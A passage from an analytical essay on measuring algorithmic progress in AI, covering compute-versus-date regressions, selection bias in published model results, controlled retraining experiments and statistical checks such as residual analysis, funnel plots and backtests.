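One critic of the analysis argued that two models with unusually high compute for their ability, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. When the analyst removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim, though he still thought the change in the average was large for so few models. He also objected more broadly that the estimates varied too widely between levels to be reliable. The method also can't show that catching up came to require more compute, because each record model must use less compute than the one before. Random errors in the compute figures can therefore create the appearance of progress but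 not of decline.

Leaving out models without compute figures can bias the slope either way. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, so omitting it makes the starting point too high and the fall too steep. Omitting an efficient private model from the end of the period makes the fall too shallow. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it is absent because it has no compute figure. If it used less compute than GPT-4, the fall at level 5 is also too steep.

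The critic also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained with particular benchmarks in mind, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer questions. Both can reduce the training compute needed for a given score without equally reducing the total compute needed for a given ability.

Ho and colleagues used nearly the same method on their own capability scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The two highest levels, where follow-up was short, both gave a factor of 2. This suggests that short follow-up doesn't always raise the estimate, but the evidence is weak because the two levels overlap and had only eight and six models. Ho and colleagues considered the method unreliable and preferred a regression-based estimate of about 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The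 least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year, possibly ten times or more. The median of 16 fits these figures much better than the average of 57, more than half of which comes from a single level with seven months of follow-up.

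## What if labs with better algorithms also use more, or less, compute?

Catch-up estimates compare only models with similar scores, so they leave most of the data unused. An analyst can instead fit one regression to every model, with a term for compute and a term for release date. The compute term is meant to measure the returns to more computation, and the date term the returns to better methods. Dividing the date coefficient by the compute coefficient gives the rate of algorithmic progress. This rate is wrong if models with more compute tend to have better or worse methods than other models from the same year.

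### Separating compute from time

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended the 2020 ImageNet data from Thompson's team to 124 models. They treat accuracy as the product of two S-curves, one for compute and one for training data. A model's position on the compute curve is

0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

with compute measured relative to AlexNet, the record-setting image classifier of 2012. A year of better methods therefore helps about as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Averaged over resampled versions of the data, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval is wide partly because quite different sets of coefficients fit these models about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions that pull most of the coefficients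 towards zero to get a stable fit.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. (Anson Ho also led the later Rosetta Stone paper.) They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard text collections, and about 231 had all the figures they needed. Their model adds the publication date Y to Hoffmann's formula:

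L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference date. The two penalties shrink each year, as if the model had more parameters and more data than it has. A token of data becomes worth e^(β_year/β) times as much each year, and a parameter e^(α_year/α) times as much. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the rate for compute is the sum of the two exponents, α_year/α + β_year/β.

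| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α (parameters) | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| β (data) | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β_year | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

The two rates are 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 and 0.036/0.040 = 0.90, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, which means it halves every 8.7 months. The published median over resampled data is 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Neither year coefficient is clearly different from zero on its own. When one is high in a resample, the other is low, so the fit estimates total progress more precisely than its split between parameters and data.

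In both studies compute rises with time, so an analyst can separate the effect of compute from that of better methods only because labs use different amounts of compute in the same year. In a linear regression with a date term, the slope on compute is exactly the slope obtained after removing the time trend from both compute and performance. The estimate therefore depends on comparing large and small models of about the same date, and these often come from different labs.

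The rules for including models can make that more common. Erdil and Besiroglu kept at most three of the top models from each paper. A paper's top models are often its largest, so this rule often removes the smaller versions and the comparisons in which the method stayed the same. Ho and colleagues also kept at most three models per paper in their main analysis, though they deliberately collected models of very different sizes.

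Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and better methods arrived together and are hard to separate. They also fitted only the 127 or so models that were not Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The central estimate barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so this smaller dataset couldn't establish whether there had been any progress.

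### When quality and compute go together

Suppose three labs each train one model a year. The typical lab increases its compute tenfold each year. One rival uses a tenth as much compute as the typical lab, and the other uses ten times as much. Ten times the compute adds one unit of performance, and better methods add another half unit each year, so the compute needed for a fixed performance really falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2, a year.

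Now suppose that the lab with the most compute also has the best methods, which are 0.2 units better than typical, while the lab with the least compute has methods 0.2 units worse than typical. Within any one year, the analyst finds that performance rises by 1.2 units for each tenfold increase in compute. The typical lab improves by 1.5 units from one year to the next. The analyst attributes 1.2 of those units to the lab's tenfold increase in compute and the remaining 0.3 to better methods.

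| Methods of the biggest spender | Slope on compute | Units a year left for better methods | Estimated fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| 0.2 units better | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8× |
| 0.2 units worse | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.5× |

An error in the slope biases the estimated factor twice in the same direction. When the slope is too steep, too little improvement is left for methods, and the analyst then divides that remainder by too large a slope. A 20% error in the slope roughly halves the estimated factor or more than doubles it, depending on the error's direction. The regression fits all nine points of a three-year dataset perfectly in every row, so a high R² would not reveal the error.

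Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, from August 2025, works this out for the model that Ho and colleagues fitted. In their formula everyone has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill lets labs differ, and writes ε for how far a lab's methods are above or below the trend for their date. A lab with quality ε gets as much out of D tokens as a typical lab gets out of e^ε · D. To keep the algebra short he looks only at data, setting the parameter penalty and the irreducible loss to zero. Taking logarithms gives

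ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

Nobody observes ε, so a regression has to leave out the last term. Let g be the yearly growth of ln D, V the variance of ln D after removing that growth, and κ the covariance between ln D and ε. With enough models, the estimates settle at

estimated β = β · (1 + κ/V)

estimated β_year = β_year − β · g · κ/V

The rate of progress is β_year/β, and its estimate is off by

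−(β_year/β + g) · κ / (V + κ)

By Whitfill's theorem, this bias has the opposite sign to κ if datasets grow over time, more data helps, methods improve, and κ is greater than −V. The condition on κ only means that the estimated slope on data stays positive. The regression therefore understates progress when labs with more data have better methods, and overstates it when they have worse methods.

The formula is easier to use when rearranged:

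estimated rate + g = (true rate + g) · β / (estimated β)

An error in the slope rescales the estimated sum of algorithmic progress and dataset growth. The analyst observes dataset growth directly, so all of the resulting error goes into the estimate of algorithmic progress. A given slope error therefore makes that estimate less accurate when datasets grow faster.

The sign of κ is hard to determine. Whitfill points out that the firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make κ positive. Labs' habit of giving big budgets to ideas that have already worked in small tests would also make it positive. But κ could be negative, because a lab with better methods may not need to scale as far. For example, if Anthropic could release a better model than xAI with much less data, and cared only about being ahead, it would have no reason to use more.

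His simulation takes the real dataset sizes and dates from the models that Ho and colleagues collected, and adds invented values of ε. The true rate is 45% a year, roughly half of what they found, and the true β is 0.37. At a correlation of 0.5 between ε and ln D, the average estimate over 1,000 runs is 16.5%. At −0.5 it is 93%. (These are continuous rates. A rate of 45% means that the data needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^0.45, or 1.6, a year, and the two wrong estimates correspond to factors of 1.2 and 2.5.)

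Under the rearranged formula, the estimated slope β has to be off by only about 25% to produce the two results, too high in one case and too low in the other. This assumes that g is about 0.95, meaning that datasets grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously, because they depend on how much ε varies between labs, which he had to assume.

### Is progress overstated ninefold?

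Whitfill also roughly estimates the real bias. Controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, give a β of around 0.37, while the pooled data gave 0.04. Since the rate is β_year/β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times smaller. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons.

The experimental figure is less certain than the comparison suggests. Hoffmann's team published 0.28, which would make the ratio seven. The 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's plots and refitted the same formula. It found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that the published confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann's team ran fewer than 500.

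There is a bigger problem with the ninefold figure. It corrects β but leaves β_year alone, and according to Whitfill's own formulas the same selection distorts both. With an estimated rate of 0.90 and g of 0.95, the rearranged formula gives a true rate of

(0.90 + 0.95) · (0.04 / 0.37) − 0.95 = −0.75

If selection explained the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, methods would have become worse, with the data needed to reach the same loss roughly doubling each year. A lab with ten times the data of another in the same year would also have to get only about an eighth as much out of each token. Both implications are implausible, so in this simplified model selection cannot explain all of the gap. It could at most have halved a true β of about 0.08, which would mean there had been no algorithmic progress.

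Much of the gap probably comes from different treatments of the irreducible loss. The experimental exponents describe only the loss above this floor, while Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero in their main model, so their exponents describe the total loss and are smaller.

To see how much smaller, take two curves from controlled experiments and calculate the slope of total loss at several levels of compute. One is Hoffmann's, with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154 for the excess. The other is from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, who trained small Transformers and got an exponent of 0.093 with a floor of 1.9. Their curve has to be extended well past their own runs for this purpose. For the pooled data, α of 0.068 and β of 0.040 imply an exponent of 0.025 if labs split compute between parameters and data in the best way.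 (Ho and colleagues give it as roughly 1/20, but that is twice what their coefficients imply.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Exponent for total loss, Hoffmann's curve | Exponent for total loss, Gundlach's curve | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^17 | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| 10^20 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| 10^22 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

About 80% of the pooled models with known compute lie within this range. At the top of the range, a controlled experiment analysed without a floor would give almost the same exponent as the pooled data, even with no selection. In the middle, the experimental exponents are 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the pooled one.

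Ho and colleagues considered both explanations. They favoured the scale of the models, because published scaling laws have similar slopes over the range that contains most of their data and diverge outside it. They gave little weight to the floor, because when they included one in their fit, it was estimated at zero and the exponents stayed at 0.068 and 0.040. But the true floor for text can't be zero, so this result probably means that it can't be estimated from their data. The two explanations also overlap, since scale changes the slope in the table only because larger models are closer to the floor.

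If the pooled exponent is small because of the floor, the estimated rate of progress may still be about right. At any given point, ignoring the floor shrinks the effects of data and time by the same factor, which cancels when the analyst divides one effect by the other.

Selection could explain some of the remaining gap. So could errors in the recorded dataset sizes, or the older types of network that make up more than half of the pooled models and seem to gain less from compute. If selection had lowered the estimated β by only a factor of 1.4, the true rate would be about 0.37 instead of 0.90, and the data needed for a given loss would fall by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5 a year instead of 2.5.

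Other estimates that agree do little to settle this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time at between six and eight months: the regression by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the prices of open models. None of them tests whether hidden quality and compute are related.

### Taking the slope from model families

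Whitfill suggests either experiments or some outside factor that changes a lab's compute but not its methods. Ho and colleagues, in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, use the nearest thing to an experiment that public data offer, which is one developer's models at several sizes. On their capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assume that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. They estimate k within three families from Meta, namely Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Each family uses a single recipe, so hidden quality can't vary with compute inside it. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. With k known, they calculate b for every other model and measure how fast it rises.

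Among models that set a record for capability when they came out, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year. Among models that set a record for b itself, meaning they used the best methods of their time whatever their size, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 9 a year, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40.

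| Source of the slope | k | Fall in compute per year, capability records | Fall in compute per year, records for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, no date term | 0.22 | 2.7× | 3.5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 8× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 30× |

The capability scores are the same in every row, so the differences come mainly from k. The first row ignores dates. Its k is too high, as the *Rosetta Stone* paper predicts, because newer models have both more compute and better methods. The paper also reports an ordinary regression on all the models with a date term, like the ones Whitfill criticises. This regression gives 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40, and its date coefficient of 0.37 implies a k of about 0.12.

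That last figure is weak evidence about the sign of κ. Among models of the same date, ten times the compute seems to improve performance by about a quarter less than it does within the average Llama family. This would happen if labs with more compute had slightly worse methods, in which case the pooled regression would overstate progress. However, random errors in the compute figures would also flatten the pooled slope, and Llama 3.1 on its own has the same k of 0.12. The *Rosetta Stone* paper treats that family's low slope as suspect and has no explanation for it.

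Taking k from families removes the link between a lab's quality and its choice of compute, but it adds other assumptions. The biggest is that the returns to compute measured from twelve models at one company hold for every lab and every year. If Meta tuned the small Llama models poorly, k is too high and progress looks too slow, which is the objection Thompson's team raised to family slopes in image recognition. The records used for b tend to be models with lucky scores or understated compute. As the number of models grows, the luckiest one gets luckier, so the record can rise even when methods don't improve. This may partly explain why the second set of estimates is higher.

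The equation also assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. The *Rosetta Stone* paper didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

### Retraining the old methods

Researchers can avoid the bias from labs' compute choices by training old and new methods themselves. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented 15 image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose pooled estimate is nearly twice as fast, think this rate is too slow. They argue that better methods reduce the compute needed by more when the target is harder, and AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by modern standards.

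Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate of progress in language models to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that progress by training small models, removing one modern component at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7 times over an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer, but the measured gain with all the changes made at once was only 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested innovations, the total stayed below 100 times.

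They then varied the scale, training Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type and fitted a power law to the excess loss. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.089 for one with its later improvements removed, but only 0.067 for the LSTM. So most of the later improvements save a roughly constant share of compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

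Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, these lines give a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan et al.'s recommended split of compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann et al.'s accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

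If a method's advantage grows with compute, the date term in a pooled regression partly measures growth in compute. The compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so such a method produces better results every year even if nobody invents anything after it. A regression that gives every method the same exponent attributes those gains to the date. Ho and colleagues tested versions of their regression in which the exponents could change over time. These predicted the performance of held-out models almost as well as their preferred version, so the pooled data couldn't rule them out.

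In Whitfill's model, hidden quality is worth the same at any scale, but Transformers helped most in large models. Labs that adopted them early therefore had more reason to train large models. If they did, labs with better methods also used more compute in those years, and a pooled regression would understate progress.

The rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger modern Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because mixture-of-experts has a constant twofold advantage over them.

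In these experiments the researchers chose the compute for every method, so unobserved differences in quality between labs can't bias the slopes. But the comparison requires a very long extrapolation. On the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it uses only about 360 times as much compute as a Transformer that matches it. Gundlach's team report that changing the gap between the exponents by 25% either way moves the total from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when they hold the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The LSTM line could also be wrong because few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might steepen it.

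The experiments also exclude gains from better training data, because every model learned from the same web text. The pooled estimates include those gains. Ho and colleagues say their regression can't show whether a model needed less data because its methods were better or because the data were better. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at around 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held constant.

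In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own 2024 estimate. The published estimates he surveys there range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess is around 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but it also covers training after the initial stage, such as teaching a model to reason. He suspects that better data accounts for much of the total. If he is right, his guess and the experimental rates differ partly because they measure different things, and correcting the slope for selection wouldn't close that gap.

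## How can the bias be detected?

Analysts can't inspect unpublished results, so they have to look for signs of selection or censoring in the published ones. Most of these signs can also have other causes. It makes sense to start with the plot, then refit the trend line on subsets of the data, and only then ask what kind of selection or censoring could have produced the pattern. The numbers from each check are worth recording, because any explanation of the missing results has to be consistent with all of them.

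### Gaps and residuals

Some scores are missing only because nobody ran the test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and 76.7% of the possible scores are missing. An analyst can list the models that have a compute figure but no score on the chosen benchmark, then look up their scores on other benchmarks. If they do better on those than scored models with similar compute, the missing scores probably aren't missing at random. This check can't find undisclosed models.

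One way to look for the bias is to fit the trend line, subtract it from every score and plot the residuals against compute. Empty corners are more informative on this plot than on the original, where any strong trend leaves the top left and bottom right nearly empty. With performance on the vertical axis, an empty upper right corner means that hardly any large models beat the trend, and an empty lower right corner means that hardly any fell short of it.

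To put numbers on this, sort the models into three or four bands by compute and calculate the standard deviation and skewness of the residuals in each. (Skewness is negative when a distribution's longer tail points down and positive when it points up.) Missing results can change the residuals' spread and shape within a band, even though their overall average stays at zero. If the scatter is normal with standard deviation σ, and every result above a limit is absent, the survivors look like this:

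| Share of models surviving | Apparent slope | Standard deviation of survivors | Skewness of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.89b | 0.94σ | −0.2 |
| 84% | 0.63b | 0.79σ | −0.6 |
| 50% | 0.36b | 0.60σ | −1.0 |
| 16% | 0.20b | 0.45σ | −1.3 |

When results are missing, the variance falls by exactly the same factor as the slope, so the standard deviation falls by the square root of that factor. This helps to distinguish missing results from benchmark saturation. Near the top of a test's S-curve, a given difference in ability changes the score less, so the slope and the standard deviation shrink by about the same factor. If the slope has dropped to 36% of its earlier value, the standard deviation should be at 60% of its earlier value with missing results, and at about 36% with saturation. Around twenty models in each band could separate the two. If the slope has dropped only to 63%, the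 analyst needs closer to eighty in each band.

Hidden failures also narrow the spread, but they make the skewness positive. The sign of the skewness is therefore the main clue to whether successes or failures are missing, but it is a weak clue. With 20 models in a band, the standard error of the skewness is about 0.55, so a value of −0.6 could easily arise by chance.

All of this assumes that the complete data would have had the same symmetrical scatter at every scale. Large labs may have fewer failures, which would narrow the spread even if no results were missing. A training run can also go wrong in more ways than it can go unexpectedly well, which would give a long lower tail. Formal tests of the residuals' shape may also be inconclusive. When Ho and colleagues tested whether residuals from their capability data followed a normal distribution, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject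 normality (p of about 0.81), but three other tests did. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is weak in the tails, where filtering has the most effect.

Some filters leave no trace in the residuals. Suppose that σ is 1 and the true slope is 1. At a given x, each extra unit of quality multiplies a model's chance of being published by the same factor, which grows from 1 at x = 0 to about 1.5 at x = 4. The published models at each x still follow a normal distribution with the original spread, but their average u rises steadily from 0 to 0.4. The fitted slope is therefore 1.1, and the residuals show no pattern.

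### Refitting on parts of the data

Refitting the trend at successive cutoff dates can reveal a filter that has changed, but not one that has stayed the same. An analyst can fit the line to all models released by the end of 2022, then by mid-2023, and so on, and plot the slope against the cutoff. A slope that starts to fall when a few big labs stop publishing compute figures is suspicious. Saving old copies of the dataset also helps, because later additions can change the slope for a period that is already over, as happened with the two versions of the ImageNet and COCO data.

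Slopes also change by chance, often by more than analysts expect. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden speed-ups in capability over time, which fits two straight segments and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. On artificial data with no speed-up, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the noisier settings. On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below the alarm threshold. An analyst who refits a compute trend at a dozen cutoffs and picks the most striking change runs a similar risk of mistaking chance variation for a real change.

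The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically insignificant change in slope as evidence that the slope was stable. Mertens and colleagues let the compute slope differ between three periods. The slope, measured in log-odds of a correct answer per tenfold increase in compute, was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the standard error of the last difference is 0.19, so the data are compatible with a third-period slope anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2.

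Splitting the data by compute instead of date can show a bend in the trend. For major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 among the 61 models below the median compute and 0.47 among the 61 above it. Ten times the compute triples the odds of a correct answer in the lower half but multiplies them by only 1.6 in the upper half. The difference shows that a single straight line describes the data poorly, but it doesn't identify the cause. Missing successes at the top would produce this pattern, but so would diminishing returns or errors in the compute figures, which are probably larger for the big proprietary models.

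Dropping each model in turn shows how much the line depends on any one of them. There is no need to rerun the regression each time, because removing model i changes the slope by

−(xᵢ − x̄) · eᵢ / [S · (1 − hᵢ)], where hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/S

Here eᵢ is the model's residual, n the number of models, x̄ their average log compute and S the sum of squared distances from that average. A model has a large effect on the slope if it lies far from both the average compute and the fitted line. This check shows whether the slope depends heavily on one or two disputed models. Dropping all of one developer's models at a time is often more useful, since disclosure decisions tend to apply to a whole lab.

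Dropping each model in turn and refitting the trend cannot show the effect of models that are already missing. In the fifteen-model example, the slope is 0.80 without the three best large models. Dropping each of the remaining twelve in turn gives slopes from 0.67 to 0.89, which excludes the true value of 1. Because this range is narrow, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the fitted slope is reliable.

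Refitting the trend on only the models with disclosed compute tests whether outside estimates are driving the result. This checks the slope itself, whereas testing whether good results and compute figures go together checks the reporting. Mertens and colleagues dropped 16 proprietary models for which they had only third-party estimates, leaving 793. This changed the best model in the data from GPT-4.5, at an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, to DeepSeek V3, at 10^25.8. They report that their qualitative findings hold, and the slope can be calculated from their decomposition of the gains. Compute accounts for 2.9 log-odds over 3.7 orders of magnitude with the estimated models and 1.5 over 1.9 without them, so the slope is about 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute in both cases.

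The stable slope is reassuring about those 16 estimates, but it was likely from the start because they make up only 2% of the data. The regression also gives several of the secretive labs their own intercepts, so those labs' models affect the slope mainly through differences within each lab. Even if the slope had moved, the analyst wouldn't know whether the estimates were wrong or the disclosed models were unrepresentative.

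If the data combine several benchmarks, it is also worth refitting the trend on different subsets of them. Ho and colleagues refitted their capability scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks, and the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all of them. They also found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading labs had reported at least once than on benchmarks that none had reported, a gap equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the comparison found no clear sign of selective reporting or of training aimed at particular benchmarks, but it can't rule out a real gap of that size.

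### Pooled slopes against family slopes

An analyst can check for the bias by fitting a line within every model family that has at least three or four sizes, averaging the slopes, and comparing that average with the slope of the pooled line.

Better methods should make the pooled line steeper even if no results are missing, and the analyst can calculate by how much. The expected excess in slope is the yearly improvement from better methods multiplied by the average number of years by which models are newer for each additional unit of ln(compute). In the data of Ho and colleagues, the pooled slope is 0.22 per unit of ln(compute) (interval 0.19 to 0.24), which is 0.052 above the Llama average. At their rate of about 0.30 units a year, better methods can explain the whole excess if models with ten times the compute are about five months newer on average, which the analyst can check against release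 dates. If larger models are newer by more than that, something is flattening the pooled line.

A pooled slope that is no steeper than the family slopes is therefore a warning sign, as it was with EfficientNet. It doesn't prove selection, because noisy compute figures and worse methods in high-compute models can also flatten the pooled line. The average family slope is also based on few families, and adding Qwen 2.5, which has a slope of 0.15, lowers it to 0.1625. If a lab leaves out its weakest small model, the family slope flattens along with the pooled one, and the comparison may miss the bias.

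### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Medical researchers have an older tool for the same problem, the funnel plot. It is used in meta-analysis, which combines many studies of one effect. The plot shows each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, one of the lower corners is empty.

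Suppose that a treatment has a true effect of 0.2, and journals print only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Nearly every study with a standard error of 0.05 gets through, and these average 0.20. Only about one in six studies with a standard error of 0.20 gets through, and those average 0.50. Egger's test looks for this pattern by fitting

estimate = β₀ + β₁ · (standard error)

with more weight on precise studies. Without selection β₁ should be near zero, and in this example it would be about 2.

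Even in medicine, the test needs care. *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates* explains that a lopsided funnel can come from selective publication or from real differences between the studies. For example, small trials might enrol sicker patients who benefit more. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns against equating an asymmetrical funnel with publication bias. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* adds that the tests have low power, so they often miss real bias.

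Egger's test, which checks whether estimates are related to their standard errors, transfers poorly to compute trends because a model's score is one point on the trend line, not an estimate of its slope. Scores are also usually published without standard errors. An analyst could calculate them from the number of test questions, but when every model takes the same test, the standard error depends only on the score. On a test of 1,000 questions, it is 1.6 percentage points at a score of 50% and 0.9 at 90%. Egger's test would therefore find a strong relationship between score and standard error whether or not the published results were biased.

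Sampling error also accounts for only a tiny part of the scatter. Among models from the same developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a gap of about 1.3 log-odds. On a test of 10,000 questions, sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 0.05.

A funnel plot still can't detect the bias if compute replaces precision, with large models treated as large studies. Performance is expected to depend on compute, so the plot would slant even with complete data. Subtracting the fitted line removes the slant by construction, whether or not results are missing.

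A funnel plot would make sense if each point were a slope with its own standard error, estimated from a single model family or controlled experiment. Anyone reading the plot would have to allow for real differences between architectures and datasets. Data are also limited, since only 17 of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed provide scores or model checkpoints from which a reader could recalculate the fit.

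### Backtests and what they can clear

In a backtest, the analyst leaves some models out of the fit and checks whether the fitted trend predicts their performance. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, a 2023 Epoch AI study by David Owen that was released as a paper in 2024, is an early example for language benchmarks. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen first used a scaling law to convert each model's parameters and data into the compute that an optimally proportioned model would need to reach the same loss. He then held out the largest models, fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against this compute for the rest, and used it to predict the held-out scores.

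Predictions of overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU had an average error of 6 percentage points when extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute, and the error grew with longer extrapolations. Scores on single tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors, which an average over tasks hides. The method also required models that had already made some progress on the test.

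Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups and predicted each group after the first from a fit to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for models at the frontier. Predicting scores directly from compute gave a root-mean-square error of 12 percentage points. The best method predicted a general capability score from release date, then used that to predict the benchmark score, with an error of 8 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with Owen's, since a root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses and the extrapolation distance here is measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues left compute out of their actual forecasts because most frontier developers no longer publish it.

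Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier capability up to the start of September 2024, a harder cutoff to forecast from because reasoning models arrived just after it. The line slightly underestimated capability over the following year.

Controlled experiments show how well extrapolation can work without a publication filter. In *Predict before you train*, extrapolations to the five larger particle-physics models had an average error of 0.26%. The team kept only the best run for each combination of compute and model size, which is a form of selection, but they applied the same rule throughout and had a record of the discarded runs.

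A long-range prediction error in pooled data isn't by itself evidence of selection, because such errors can occur even within a single model family with no results withheld. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems. They fitted a curve to all the checkpoints below a compute cap, predicted the performance of the model trained with the most compute, then raised the cap and repeated. When each model had one attempt per problem, the error in the negative logarithm of the success rate settled at about 10%, but only once the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. For a true success rate of 5%, a 10% error means predicting somewhere between 3.7% and 6.7%. With smaller models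 alone, the fitted exponent was also unreliable.

A good backtest is even weaker evidence that selection is absent, because the held-out models have usually passed through the same filter as the rest. For example, under the filter that had no visible effect on the residuals, the average performance of published models rises by 1.1 per tenfold increase in compute at every scale. An analyst who fits the line to x = 0, 1 and 2 predicts 4.4 at x = 4, which matches the published average exactly, but the average of all the models that labs trained at x = 4 is 4.0. At x = 6 the line is 0.6 units too high for a typical model, equivalent to a fourfold difference in compute.

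This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next published score, provided that the filter stays the same. It matters a great deal to a lab deciding whether to pay for a training run, because the lab will get its result whether or not anyone publishes it. A more demanding backtest uses models that entered the test set some other way. For example, Zhang and colleagues checked their frontier curves on later open models that they had evaluated themselves.

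### Simulating a suspected filter

The remaining option is to simulate data with the suspected bias and check whether they resemble the real data. To do this, the analyst needs a specific suspicion, such as "labs don't release large models that score below their predecessors".

1. Keep the real compute figures and add plausible ones for the models that might be missing.
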